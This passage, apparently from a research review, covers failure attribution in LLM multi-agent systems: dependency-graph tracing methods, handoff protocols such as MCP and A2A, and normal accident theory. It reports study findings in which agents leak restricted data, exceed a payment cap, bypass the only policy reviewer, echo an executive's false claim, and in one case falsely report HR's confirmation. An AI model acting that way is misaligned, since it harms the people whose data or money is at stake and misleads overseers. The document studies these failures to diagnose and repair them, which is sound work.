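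The findings may not apply to stronger models. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.396 with the tool instructions and 0.398 with all five parts, so the interference almost disappeared. It's also unclear how far the findings apply to multi-agent systems. Parts of a prompt compete for one model's attention, whereas agents can respond to one another, act at different times and use up shared resources.

### Pair indices for real failures

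Of the studies discussed here, *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to attributing real failures. It applies Shapley values to the runs in Who&When, but it scores agents one at a time, multiplying each agent's Shapley value by the improvement expected if that agent alone had performed normally. In version two, if performing normally means refusing to pay, all three final scores are therefore zero, even though each agent has a Shapley value of ⅓.

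None of these studies reports pair indices for the agents in a real failure. Measuring them requires a copy of the system that can run safely without some of its agents, a justified choice of what replaces those agents, and enough repetitions to separate an interaction from noise. For a small system, these requirements are harder to meet than testing every coalition, since five agents have 32 combinations, as many as Liu tested.

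## Tracing errors through graphs of messages between agents

Measuring an interaction index requires rerunning the system without some of its agents, but after many failures an investigator has only the trace. The trace still contains evidence of couplings, because agents read one another's messages and build on one another's results. A message dependency graph shows these dependencies, with steps as nodes and an edge from each step to every later step that used it. An investigator can follow the edges back from a wrong answer.

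### Turning a trace into a graph

In the manufacturer's case, a graph would connect the misread chart to the forecast, the forecast to the order, and the order to the invoice. If other agents had exchanged twenty messages about shipping after the forecast and before the order, those messages would appear between the two steps in the trace but not on the path connecting them in the graph.

A program can find some edges mechanically. *AGENTTRACE* (Wang, 2026) uses three kinds. A sequence edge joins two consecutive actions by the same agent, a communication edge joins the sending of a message to its receipt, and a data edge joins the action that produced a value to an action that used it. In the test traces, 61% of the edges were sequence edges, which are weak evidence because an agent's consecutive actions may be unrelated.

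Most dependencies in a conversation between agents are implicit, because an agent can repeat a figure without mentioning where it came from. Developers can instruct agents to name their sources as they work, or have a language model infer the sources afterwards. *DeFA* combines rules and inference. First, a language model writes matching rules based on the message formats, such as pairing each tool request with the next result, and an ordinary program applies them to the whole trace. The model then adds edges for dependencies that the formats don't show, such as when an agent calculates with a number that another agent retrieved ten steps earlier.

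Edges can record other relations. *BLADE* also looks for steps that repeat, contradict or repair earlier ones. Repairs are particularly useful to identify, because an error that a later agent corrected probably didn't cause the failure.

### Order in time and flow of information

The argument for graphs is that the order of events can be a poor guide to which events influenced which. *GraphTracer* (Zhang, You and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an agent retrieves outdated data at step 2, and agents at steps 6, 9 and 13 process it correctly. At step 18, an agent combining the results finds that they contradict newer information. Someone who reads the log for the first sign of trouble will blame step 18, even though its agent did nothing wrong. Following the graph's edges back from step 18 leads to the retrieval at step 2.

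This is a fair criticism of how AI judges read logs, but not of the definition of a decisive error. Correcting step 2 would have made the run succeed, so under that definition the decisive error is already step 2 rather than step 18.

GraphTracer builds its graph from agents' citations of earlier outputs and flags pairs that contradict each other. It collects every node with a path to the failed answer and ranks these nodes by how much later work depends on them. It then corrects the information at one node, carries the correction forward to everything that depends on that node, and calls the node a root cause if the run now succeeds.

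Without seeing the correct answers, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on graphs of this kind found the labelled step in 28.0% of the hand-crafted Who&When runs and 44.4% of the algorithm-generated ones. AgenTracer, a model of the same size that reads runs as sequences, found it in 20.7% and 38.3%, respectively. The two models had different training data, so the graph may not account for the whole difference.

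### Auditing each handoff

A dependency shows where an agent got its information but not whether it used the information properly. *BLADE*, from October 2026, adds a check on each use. In its main example, a program correctly reports that the US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart are Braintree and Honolulu. The next agent introduces an error by misreading this as Honolulu and Quincy, and later steps repeat the wrong pair through to the final answer.

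The method relies on Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of options instead of text. It has four stages:

1. For each step, Jev answers four multiple-choice questions about which earlier step it mainly relies on, repeats, contradicts or repairs. "None" is always an option. Any answer with a probability of at least 0.3 becomes an edge.
2. For each step, the method selects up to two of the earlier steps that it most probably relies on. These pairs are the handoffs to audit.
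3. Jev compares each use of a source with the requirements in the task and chooses one of nine labels.
4. Jev reads the whole trace again, together with the edges and the audit findings, and names the first decisive error.

| Group | Label | How the step used its source |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | Faithful use | Accurately and as the task required |
| Kept | Unrelated | Not at all |
| Kept | Unknown | The trace doesn't show how |
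| Breach | Unverified adoption | It treated a guess or an example as fact |
| Breach | Inapplicable use | It relied on information that didn't fit the task, such as figures for the wrong year |
| Breach | Misinterpretation | It misread or distorted the source |
| Breach | Correction with new error | It fixed one problem and introduced another |
| Inherited or repaired | Propagation | It passed on an existing problem without adding one |
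| Inherited or repaired | Correction | It fixed a problem without adding one |

The method drops the "kept" labels and any finding about a step that is only evidence, such as a tool result. The remaining findings, the edges and the task's requirements form what *BLADE* calls a blame graph. Jev is warned that the relations in the graph may be wrong, and it can still choose a step with no finding.

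The idea of a breach comes from programming. In 2002, the computer scientists Robert Findler and Matthias Felleisen described contracts that specify what a function may receive and what it must return. If a value breaks the contract, the software identifies which side failed to meet its obligation. BLADE's contracts are looser because nobody has written them down, so Jev has to judge whether an agent preserved its source's meaning, kept uncertain claims uncertain and met the task's requirements.

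This kind of audit can easily overlook a missing check if nobody required it. In the compensation cap example, no handoff requires Retention to ask about earlier credits, so Retention breaks no contract by ignoring them. If Support had mentioned its payment and Retention had not used the message, the correct label would be "unrelated", which counts as keeping the contract.

### How much the graph and the audits help

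*BLADE* was tested on 1,228 failed runs from five parts of Who&When and Who&When Pro, without being given the correct answers. Its accuracy in finding the labelled step was 2.2 to 11.1 percentage points higher, 5.6 on average, than Jev achieved by reading the whole log at once. No other method did better on any part, but binary search, which uses no graph, tied with it on two.

Another experiment on four of the parts separated the effect of the edges from that of the audits. The table shows the percentage of runs in which Jev identified the labelled step. Magentic-One and DyLAN produced the runs with injected errors.

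| Failed runs | Trace alone | With dependencies | With dependencies and audits | With both, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-crafted | 24.1 | 27.6 | 31.0 | 25.9 |
| Algorithm-generated | 50.0 | 51.6 | 54.0 | 52.4 |
| Magentic-One, injected | 78.7 | 78.4 | 80.9 | 76.7 |
| DyLAN, injected | 52.6 | 53.9 | 56.6 | 52.0 |

Dependencies alone brought anything from a gain of 3.5 points to a small loss. The audits added another 2.4 to 3.4 points on each of the four parts. In total, they corrected 34 of Jev's answers and made 5 correct ones wrong.

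The shuffled version attached the same edges and findings to random pairs of steps. Shuffling lowered accuracy on all four parts, so Jev benefited from more than a longer prompt. The result is convincing for the 811 Magentic-One runs. On the natural failures in the first two rows, however, the full method beat the shuffled version by only three and two runs, respectively, and even shuffled evidence did slightly better than none.

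The audit findings were also much more informative about injected errors than about natural ones. In the Magentic-One runs, 59.5% of the decisions that Jev marked as breaches were the labelled step. In the original Who&When runs, the figure was 11.9%, compared with 5.2% for decisions without a finding. A developer who checked a flagged handoff in a natural failure would therefore usually be looking at a different step from the one the annotators labelled. Some of those breaches may be real mistakes, since a natural run can contain several and the benchmark labels only one.

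### What an edge means in other methods

AgentTrace ranked the right step first in 94.9% of 550 synthetic failures and took 0.12 seconds per trace, because it doesn't use a language model for the diagnosis. Most of this accuracy came from information about each step's position in the trace, which gave 87.3% by itself, while features of the graph's structure gave 34.5%. Position was a very good clue because Wang had placed 60% of the bugs at the second or third step. Wang argues that early mistakes matter most in real systems too, which is plausible, but results from a benchmark built this way can't confirm it.

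*From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) presents CHIEF, which represents a run as a graph with three levels: subtasks, agents and single steps. Edges between steps record the data passed from one step to another. Each higher-level edge is a hypothesis that a particular deviation upstream would explain a particular anomaly downstream.

Giving the judge this graph without the rest of the method raised step accuracy on the hand-crafted runs from 5.2% to 19.0%, but lowered agent accuracy from 50.0% to 37.9%. The full method, which also writes acceptance criteria for each subtask and checks whether an apparent error came from upstream, reached 29.3% step accuracy and 77.6% agent accuracy. In all these tests, the judge had the correct answers.

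*DeFA* builds a second graph of how suspected errors spread, and removing only that graph's edges from the final stage cut step accuracy on Who&When from 52.7% to 40.2%. Each of these edges comes with an explanation of how the later step used the information and how that affected the outcome, so they are closer to BLADE's audit findings than to plain dependencies. The drop is therefore fairly consistent with the finding that edges alone do little.

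| Method | What an edge means | Final output |
|---|---|---|
| GraphTracer | A later output cites an earlier one | One step and the path from it to the failure |
| BLADE | A later step relies on, repeats, contradicts or repairs an earlier one | One step |
| AgentTrace | One action followed, received or used another | A ranked list of steps |
| CHIEF | A step passed on data, or an upstream deviation would explain a later anomaly | One agent and one step |
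| DeFA | A later step used an earlier one, or its error spread there | One step, its agent and a kind of error |

All five methods examine relations between steps but report individual steps as the answer, though the graphs don't require this. BLADE could report the labelled handoffs it already lists, but Who&When has no label for a faulty handoff, so naming one would earn no score. CHIEF's limitations section acknowledges that the method looks for a single cause because the benchmark does, and that it may not work when several small deviations add up to a failure.

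### Links between kinds of error

*EDGE* (Hou, Pitre and colleagues, 2026) looks for all the errors in a trace. The nodes in its graph are kinds of error, such as formatting errors or premature termination, and the edges summarise patterns across many runs. It uses the traces in TRAIL and 393 from MAST, a collection of traces labelled with the kinds of failure they contain.

An edge from A to B has to pass two tests, which follow the philosopher Patrick Suppes's account of probabilistic causes. In traces with both errors, A must come first at least 55% of the time. B must also be more common in traces with A than in those without it, so that

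P(B | A) − P(B | not A) ≥ 0.05.

These tests left 27 possible edges for TRAIL and 43 for MAST. A second procedure, developed to model how cancers progress, then reduced these to graphs without cycles, with 13 edges for TRAIL and 23 for MAST.

Errors can occur together without one causing the other, so Hou and colleagues also tested the edges by intervention. To test an edge from error A to error B, a language model repaired A in a trace, and the run continued from there with the original tool results. If A was gone, another model call checked whether B still occurred. An edge passed if repairing A lowered B's rate by more than 15 percentage points. Twelve of the 13 TRAIL edges passed, as did 11 of the 23 MAST edges.

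The TRAIL result is stronger because the agents were run again. For MAST, a language model simulated the continuation, and in about 70% of cases the judge couldn't determine the effect. Even for TRAIL, one edge was based on a single successful repair. The formula also compares each rerun with an original trace chosen because B occurred in it, so B could sometimes be absent from the rerun by chance.

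To diagnose a new trace, a judge first lists the errors it finds. It then uses the graph to identify other errors that tend to follow them, and checks whether these are present. Hou and colleagues measured performance with F1, which combines the share of real errors found with the share of reported errors that were real. F1 rose in 22 of 24 comparisons. For GPT-4o, it rose from 18.7% to 28.3% on TRAIL's general-assistant traces and from 22.9% to 30.0% on MAST. Two models also improved on traces that were not used to build the graph.

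The method is much better at identifying which errors occurred than at locating them. On TRAIL's coding traces, the best model got both the type and the location of an error right only 2% of the time.

The edges that passed the repair test didn't guide the judge especially well. On the general-assistant traces, a graph of only those edges beat a graph of random edges with two of five open models and did worse with the other three. With the addition of edges based only on order and frequency, the graph beat the random one with four of the five. Evidently, an edge can be a useful hint about where to look without being a tested cause. Hou and colleagues recommend the smaller, tested graph for planning repairs.

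### Correct and incorrect senders

Another kind of graph has numbers on its edges. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability that each agent's answer is wrong. An agent that receives a message may correct an error in it or replace a correct answer with a mistake, but the closest earlier method assumed that a sender's error could only increase the receiver's risk.

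Their method, IE-Prop, therefore estimates two effects for each message, δ₀ in case the sender was correct and δ₁ in case it was incorrect. A neural network calculates both from the text of the exchange, including the receiver's reply. Since nobody knows at that point whether the sender was correct, the method weights the effects by *r*, its estimate of the probability that the sender was wrong:

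δ = (1 − r) δ₀ + r δ₁.

It adds δ for each sender to a score for the receiver alone, then converts the total *x* into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The calculation starts with the first agent and works forward, so each agent's estimated risk affects the next one's.

Suppose the receiver's own score is −1, a risk of 27%, and the sender has a 30% chance of being wrong. If the receiver tends to adopt the sender's errors, with δ₀ = −0.5 and δ₁ = 2, then δ = 0.7 × (−0.5) + 0.3 × 2 = 0.25, and the risk rises to 32%. If the reply instead suggests that the receiver would have caught an error, δ₁ might be −1. Then δ = −0.65, and the risk falls to 16%.

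Ganguly and colleagues tested the method on teams of four small Qwen3 agents. In 46 of 54 comparisons on mathematics and medical questions, the method separated right from wrong final answers better than a model that read only the receiver's text. Messages between agents therefore contain evidence about errors that is missing from the receiver's output.

The two effects do not reliably describe what happened in a handoff, so Ganguly and colleagues call them predictive associations, not causes. They tested the effects by telling the model which senders were correct, then swapping those labels. If δ₀ and δ₁ meant what their definitions suggest, the swap should have made predictions much worse. It did when the agents worked in sequence, but it made little difference when every agent read all the earlier agents' messages, and it improved predictions when a final agent summarised three specialists.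 Extra training brought the effects into line with their definitions and left the method's ordinary accuracy almost unchanged.

### Why a path does not show a joint cause

A dependency graph of the compensation cap could miss the coupling, because Retention never looked up Support's payment and so no edge connects the two. An investigator could add a node for the customer's total, with an edge from each payment, but the graph still wouldn't show how the payments combine. The three companies, whose agents pay $15 each in one, $25 in another and $45 in the third, would all have the same graph of three payments leading to one total, although the number of payments needed to breach the cap differs.

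An edge shows that something from one step reached another. It doesn't show what would have happened without that input, or whether the other inputs would have been enough to produce the same result. To find out, an investigator needs a rule for how each node combines its inputs, like the equations in Halpern's definition of causation, or has to rerun the system with different sets of steps changed.

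The methods above mostly change one thing at a time. GraphTracer corrects single nodes, so it would find no root cause in version two of the cap. EDGE repairs single errors, so if either of two errors was enough to cause a third, repairing one would leave the third in place, and both edges could fail the test. IE-Prop has a term for each sender but none for a pair of senders.

*BLADE* may miss dependencies because it has Jev judge which single step each step mainly relies on, with probabilities that add up to 1 across the options. If a step drew equally on four earlier ones, Jev would probably give each no more than 0.25, and the graph would record no dependency on any of them.

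Graphs can still greatly narrow the search for joint causes. Two actions can produce a harm together only if both affect it, so an investigator can ignore pairs in which either action has no path to the failure. In a run with 338 actions, of which 40 had such a path, this would reduce the number of pairs from 56,953 to 780. Ignoring the other pairs is safe only if the graph includes shared budgets and records as well as messages.

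### What happens to a feedback loop

Edges that always point forward in time can't form a cycle, and GraphTracer explicitly requires graphs without cycles to exclude circular reasoning. If each credit prompts a customer to complain again, and each complaint brings another credit, the graph shows a chain of alternating credits and complaints. The chain is accurate, since no single credit caused itself. But someone who follows it backwards will arrive at the first credit or the first complaint. Removing that step would have prevented this chain, but the next customer could start another.

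The repetition is a better clue to what needs repair. BLADE's "repeats" edges preserve some of it, and CHIEF collects repeating steps into a "loop group". CHIEF then attributes the failure to the planning agent if that agent kept issuing the same instruction despite repeated errors. If the planner changed its approach and the results stayed bad, CHIEF attributes the failure to the agent carrying out the plan. This is sensible when one agent is stuck, but it doesn't fit a loop in which each agent responds reasonably to the other.

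EDGE's rules prevent cycles in its graph, even though its nodes are kinds of error that can recur. Two kinds of error can't each come first in 55% of the same traces, so at most one direction between them passes the order test. The later selection removes any longer cycles. If planning errors and tool errors make each other more likely, the graph can show only one of these two effects.

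## Protocols and handoff formats as the faulty part

A message dependency graph shows which messages an agent used, but not what those messages left out. If a customer handoff form has no field for earlier credits, every agent can fill it in correctly and the next agent will still lack information it needs. Reid and colleagues list lost and misread information among six main ways multi-agent systems fail. When the format causes the loss, correcting one agent's message fixes that run but not later ones.

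### What a handoff has to carry

In a case that Ma and colleagues built for *EAIR*, a sales team wants to renew a customer's contract at an 18% discount. A finance manager tentatively supports the idea in a meeting, but only the pricing committee can approve it, and nobody has asked the committee. The researchers' agents turned the meeting into a summary, a customer record, a forecast and finally an email to the customer.

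The later agents need to know more than the size of the discount.

| What the next agent needs | In the discount case | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Content | An 18% discount on renewal | The customer gets the wrong offer |
| Certainty | The manager only leans towards it | A tentative view becomes a firm one |
| Source | One manager, speaking personally | The view passes for the finance department's |
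| Decision status | No decision, and no request submitted | The email announces an approval |
| The requester's permissions | Sales may propose the discount but not grant it | An agent with more authority grants it anyway |
| Open issues | The committee still has to decide | Nobody asks the committee |

The summaries preserved content much better than qualifications. Of the 146 first summaries that a judge model assessed, none got the scope of the request wrong, but 137 left out the manager's uncertainty.

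The true status was then hard to enter in the customer record. The status field offered four values, none of which meant that one manager was in favour and the committee didn't know. The software also rejected notes longer than 200 characters. The decision status was wrong in 2% of the first summaries and 29% of the customer records.

Later agents often made this worse. In 50 runs, an agent had to combine the customer record and the deal summary when they disagreed. It chose the version closer to a firm commitment 41 times and never pointed out the contradiction.

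### What MCP and A2A standardise

Companies increasingly use two open protocols, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to connect agents to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A) to connect agents to each other. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* describes the two as complementary.

The current version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), from July 2026, has no built-in sessions. According to MCP's *Key Changes* (2026), every request includes its protocol version and the client's capabilities. A server that needs to link calls must issue an identifier, which the client sends back as an ordinary argument.

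The Model Context Protocol makes permission checks optional, and WorkOS (2026), a vendor of login software, reports that this is still true of the July version. Systems that do check permissions use tokens, which are digital passes that give the holder a particular kind of access. The protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires a server to accept only tokens meant for it and forbids it from passing them on. The server needs a separate token to call another service.

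This rule is sensible because it stops a token for one service from working on another. But it also means the original requester's permissions don't carry over automatically. Depending on how the parties set it up, the second token might reflect what the requester is allowed to see, or only what the server is allowed to see.

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* defines how agents communicate when they may belong to different companies and can't inspect each other's memory or tools. An agent publishes a card that describes its skills and how to reach it. Other agents send it messages containing text, files or structured data, and it can track the work as a task with an identifier and a status.

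AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from a project that develops identity software for agents, lists every field in an A2A message. There are fields for the content, the sender's role, related tasks and optional extras, but none for certainty, decision status or the requester's permissions. There is also no field for the action the sender wants, so the receiver has to infer it from the text.

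A2A requires agents to check whether a caller may access a task. An agent can pause a task to ask for authorization, and the request can travel up a chain of agents until it reaches a person. However, the protocol doesn't define what the resulting permission covers, how long it lasts or how to revoke it.

Companies can add the missing fields through extensions, so if a company's agents lose a requester's permissions when communicating over A2A, the faulty part is usually the company's own message format, not A2A. The receiver also needs an independent way to check such a field. AGNTCY warns that an agent could otherwise gain access by declaring authority it doesn't have.

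There is some movement towards a common approach. *AI-Auth* (2026), a draft at the internet standards body IETF, would have systems preserve the user's context through delegation and take it into account in each authorization decision.

### A test that varies one side at a time

A missing field in a format doesn't establish that the format caused a failure, since the agents might have failed anyway. To find out, an investigator can change only the protocol, then only the agents.

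Let f(P, A) be the failure rate with protocol P and agents A. If P₀ and A₀ are the current protocol and agents, and P₁ and A₁ are the alternatives, then

- the effect of the protocol is f(P₀, A₀) − f(P₁, A₀), and
- the effect of the agents is f(P₀, A₀) − f(P₀, A₁).

The table gives invented results for a system that currently fails in 80% of runs.

| New protocol, same agents | Same protocol, new agents | What the result suggests |
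|---|---|---|
| 5% | 75% | The protocol is the part to repair |
| 75% | 5% | The agents are the part to repair |
| 5% | 5% | Either repair is enough |
| 75% | 75% | Neither repair is enough alone, so test both together |

When either repair is enough on its own, the test can't show which part was at fault, and the company can reasonably choose the cheaper or more dependable repair. As with the interaction indices, the result also depends on which alternatives are tested. A protocol might look harmless only because the investigator tried a poor replacement.

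The tasks, deadlines and incentives have to stay the same in every comparison. The investigator should also measure how much legitimate work the agents complete, because a protocol that blocked every message would prevent all leaks.

### Ten models in the same workflows

In effect, Ma and colleagues ran the second half of this test in their main experiments. They kept each workflow the same and ran it with ten models from seven companies, none of them Anthropic or Google. They analysed 1,158 runs across five workflows, including 138 from supplementary tests.

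| Workflow | Failure | Runs with the failure | Lowest and highest rate for one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer credits | Permitted payments together exceed a $40 cap | 47 of 60 | 2 of 6, 6 of 6 |
| Discount request | The email misstates the status of the decision or request | 38 of 150 | 1 of 15, 9 of 15 |
| Delegated question | Restricted data reaches an employee who may not see it | 70 of 90 | 1 of 9, 9 of 9 |
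| Contract review | The orchestrator bypasses the only reviewer with the company's policies | 149 of 240 | 4 of 24, 22 of 24 |
| Outage report | The report repeats a powerful vice-president's false explanation | 24 of 120 | 0 of 12, 8 of 12 |

The failure occurred with all ten models in the first four workflows and with six in the outage test. The outage test had 480 runs, but the table covers only those in which a vice-president with power over the reviewer's staffing and appraisal made the false claim. When an intern made the same claim, only 1.7% of reports repeated it.

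The handoff format in the contract test also dropped information. The orchestrator passed the chosen reviewer's findings to an approver on a summary template with no field for the reviewer's identity. The approver learned the reviewer's identity in only 9 of 240 runs, so it usually couldn't tell a legal review from a general analyst's opinion.

In the delegation test, an employee asks an assistant an ordinary planning question. The assistant can't read the relevant record, so it asks a specialist agent in HR, finance or security. The specialist can read the whole record, but the message it receives contains only the question, not the employee's permissions. In 73 runs the specialist returned restricted data, and in 70 of these the assistant passed it on.

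These figures come from a judge model that also counted paraphrases. A search for exact copies of marked text found only 32 leaks, but a separate search for telltale phrases matched the judge's results in 84 of 90 runs, so the higher figure is credible.

The researchers deliberately made this workflow vulnerable. They told the specialist to trust the assistant and to answer completely, and the database didn't restrict access to individual fields. The 78% leak rate is good evidence that this design is dangerous with many models, but it is not an estimate of how often company agents leak data.

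### Different formats with the same models

In the discount test, Ma and colleagues also varied the workflow while keeping the same ten models. One version added four fields to the customer record, including details of the approver. Another added an instruction for agents to prefer the less committal of two conflicting records. They ran each version 30 times.

| Version | Email with wrong status | Email with correct status | No email sent |
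|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9 | 12 | 9 |
| Richer customer record | 12 | 13 | 5 |
| Cautious rule for disagreements | 5 | 16 | 9 |

The richer record didn't help and may have made things slightly worse. Agents also consulted the approver least often in this version. Ma and colleagues suggest that agents may treat a completed approval field as evidence that someone has done the review. That is plausible, but they haven't tested it directly.

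The cautious rule looks more promising because it reduced errors without stopping more emails. In a third change, the approver was automatically sent a question about the discount. This got a response in 29 of 30 runs, but 7 emails still had the wrong status. An answer that arrives during the process doesn't necessarily lead to corrections in records that agents have already written.

With 30 runs per version, differences of three or four errors could easily be chance. The results are still a reason not to assume that a format with more fields is better, because someone has to keep the fields accurate and later agents have to use them.

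### Retests after repairs

Ma and colleagues then repaired one diagnosed failure in each workflow and ran each repaired version 20 times. The targeted failure occurred in 3 of the 100 runs, all in the discount workflow.

For the delegation workflow, the repair added four compulsory parts to each request:

1. the employee who originally asked
2. the person or project that the question is about
3. the fields that this employee may see
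4. the question itself

Trusted software takes the identities from the running system and the permitted fields from company policy. It rejects incomplete requests before the specialist runs, and writing the employee's identity into the question doesn't satisfy the check. The repair also adds an instruction for the specialist to return only information the employee may see.

No restricted data reached the employee in any of the 20 runs. All 20 also passed the test for answering the question, but that test required only a non-empty answer with at least one relevant keyword. In one run, the software rejected three requests to the finance specialist, and the assistant answered from a public directory instead. That answer was safe and probably still useful to the employee, but the delegation had failed.

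The retests changed the model as well as the format, so comparing them with the original 70 leaks in 90 runs doesn't isolate the format's effect. They all used GPT-5.6 Sol, which wasn't among the ten models in the original delegation runs. Without the repair, 20 safe runs would be almost impossible if GPT-5.6 Sol leaked as often as those models did on average, but would have about a 9% chance if it leaked only as often as the model with one leak in nine runs. The repair very likely helped, but running GPT-5.6 Sol on the original workflow would have made the evidence much stronger.

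The other repairs need separate assessments:

- **Customer credits:** the payment system now adds up a customer's credits before each payment. No run exceeded the cap, as we'd expect if the program works, whichever model the agents use.
- **Outage report:** an independent check now has to support the stated cause before an agent can record it. No report blamed the vendor falsely, and all 20 were complete.
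- **Contract review:** an agent can't authorise a signature without evidence of a real legal review. All 20 runs correctly referred the contract to someone else, but every contract was defective, so the test can't show whether the check would let a sound one through.
- **Discount request:** a stricter check before sending left 3 wrong emails in 20 runs. The 95% confidence interval runs from 5% to 36%, which includes the original rate of 25%, so there is no clear evidence that this repair worked.

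Zero failures in 20 runs is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 16%. The combined figure of 3% is an average over five different repairs on one model, not the failure rate of any particular system.

A repair can also leave a related problem in place. Audits of the retests found cases in which finance rejected a credit and another agent then paid it on its own authority. The total stayed under the cap, so the repaired check did not stop the payment. To prevent this, the system would also have to pass the rejection on to later agents.

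### Whether a better model would have asked

Someone could object that the formats weren't at fault, because a competent agent would have noticed the missing information and asked for it. Differences between models give this objection some support. With the same message format, one model leaked restricted data in one of nine runs, while four others leaked it in all nine.

The objection is also fairly strong for the compensation cap. In about two thirds of the 48 runs that exceeded it, the agent whose payment pushed the total over the cap could already see how much the customer had received. In one run, the billing agent read that the customer had received $40 and paid another $10, and the next agent read $50 and paid $15. A form with a field for earlier credits wouldn't have been enough in these cases, because the agents also needed to know about the cap. It was in a handbook that few of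 them searched, and only one agent explicitly acknowledged it.

But the workflow discouraged agents from checking the payment history. Each check took six simulated minutes, and agents had only six to ten minutes to meet most of their targets. Larger payments also improved customer satisfaction scores. A more careful model might have checked anyway, but the company could fix the problem more reliably by making the check automatic.

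A better model can improve the handling of delegated questions only to a limited extent if the message stays the same. Suppose a manager may see an employee's performance rating but a colleague may not, and both send the same question through an assistant to a specialist agent. If the specialist receives identical input, it reveals the rating to each with the same probability, *d*. It wrongly informs the colleague with probability *d* and wrongly refuses the manager with probability 1 − *d*. These error rates add up to 1 for any model, so a more cautious model leaks less only by refusing more people who are entitled to an answer.

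A specialist can get around this limit by finding out who is asking. The delegation test gave specialists a channel through which they could get the employee's identity and permissions. They used it in only 6 of 90 runs, always after reading the restricted record. They asked things like which fiscal year the question concerned, but never what the employee was allowed to see. When the replies included the employee's permissions anyway, no specialist used them to limit its answer.

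This is good evidence that adding an optional channel isn't enough, but weaker evidence that the models couldn't have used one properly, because the tool was described only as sending a question to the other agent, with no mention of permissions. An obvious test would be to give the same models a clearer description.

Choosing a better model is also hard, because no model was safest in all five workflows. GPT-5.5 leaked data in three of nine runs but exceeded the cap in six of six. GPT-5.6 Terra exceeded the cap in two of six but leaked data in six of nine. The average correlation between the models' rankings in different workflows was only 0.36. Ma and colleagues estimate that if the models had the same safety ranking in every workflow, the correlation would usually be higher than this, even with random variation.

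A low leak rate doesn't necessarily reflect good judgement either. Llama 3.3 70B had the lowest rate, but in one of its runs without a leak, the HR specialist returned a meaningless fragment of code. The assistant then falsely told the employee that HR had confirmed a colleague's move to another team.

Future models may well check what a requester is permitted to do more often, and companies should prefer models that do. But a company that relies on this behavior has to retest whenever it changes a model or an instruction. If the software attaches the requester's permissions to every request, the specialist agent no longer has to find them out, although the company still has to test whether the agent follows them.

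## Normal accident theory: failures in which no part has failed

A better handoff format helps when its designers know what the next agent will need, but it protects less against dependences that nobody expected. The sociologist Charles Perrow studied such dependences in power plants, ships and aircraft, and concluded that some systems will eventually have accidents that nobody can foresee or prevent. His normal accident theory is probably the best-known argument that a failure can result from a system's design rather than from any single part.

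### Complexity and coupling

Perrow set out the theory in the book *Normal accidents*, published in 1984. It relies on two properties of a system.

Interactive complexity is the extent to which parts can affect one another in ways that are unplanned or unfamiliar, and hard to understand at the time. The 1999 edition describes an unintended connection between a tank and the engine room on a tanker that grazed a submerged wreck near New Orleans. Oil leaked from the damaged tank into the pump room, which happened to be next to it, and then along a shaft into the hot engine room, where it turned to gas and exploded.

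Tight coupling means that one event leads to the next with little time or slack in between. Perrow (2001), in *Accidents, Normal*, lists its signs: operators can't delay a process or change the order of its steps, there is only one way to reach the goal, supplies are limited, and the only backups are those the designers provided.

He placed systems on a chart according to both properties.

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
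|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dams | Nuclear plants, chemical plants |
| Loose coupling | Assembly lines | Universities |

A failure in a dam spreads quickly but is easy to understand. Universities are full of unexpected interactions, but someone can usually cover for an absent teacher. In a nuclear plant, small failures can combine in ways that confuse the operators, and the effects can spread before anyone works out what is happening.

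Perrow expected such accidents because every part can fail and designers can't anticipate every combination of failures. A system with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. Extra safety devices add parts that can also fail. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) gives the example of a Michigan reactor that partly melted in 1966 after a piece of metal, installed as an additional safety feature, broke off and blocked the coolant. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because he thought they were an unavoidable, though rare, consequence of how certain systems work.

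### Three Mile Island

Perrow developed the theory after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on March 28, 1979. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the accident began when the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped. The reactor shut down automatically, pressure rose, and a relief valve opened. The valve then stuck open, letting cooling water escape.

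The control panel indicated that the valve was closed. *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (Perrow, 1981) explains that the indicator showed only what signal the valve had received, not its actual position. No instrument measured the water level in the reactor core, so the operators relied on the level in a connected tank, the pressurizer. Because that level was high, they cut back the emergency cooling water to keep the tank from filling completely, and the core overheated and partly melted.

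Several parts had clearly failed. Besides the relief valve, a faulty check valve had probably started the accident, and workers had left two other valves closed after a test. In his later article, Perrow counts four failures and argues that the staff could easily have handled any one of them on its own.

The presidential commission on the Three Mile Island accident put most of the blame on the operators. Perrow thought this judgment relied on hindsight. Operators at an Ohio plant had also cut back the water in a similar accident in 1977, and some of the manufacturer's own experts shared the operators' fear of overfilling the pressurizer.

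Three Mile Island would have had several decisive errors under Zhang and colleagues' definition. According to TMIA's *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, the accident would have stayed minor if the valve had closed properly, if the operators had noticed the problem and closed a backup valve, or if they had left the emergency pumps on. The definition's tie-break would select the stuck valve because it came first. Perrow considered the trigger unimportant compared with the interaction.

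### Small failures and no failures

*How Complex Systems Fail*, a short list of principles about accidents, generalises this pattern by claiming that each small failure is necessary for a catastrophe and only the combination is sufficient. Version one of the compensation cap fits this description, but version two doesn't, because no single payment was necessary for the breach.

A bigger difference is that no agent failed in either version. Perrow wrote about failures that combine, and Dulac and colleagues point out that accidents can also happen when working components interact unsafely. Their claim is stronger, and Three Mile Island is not evidence for it.

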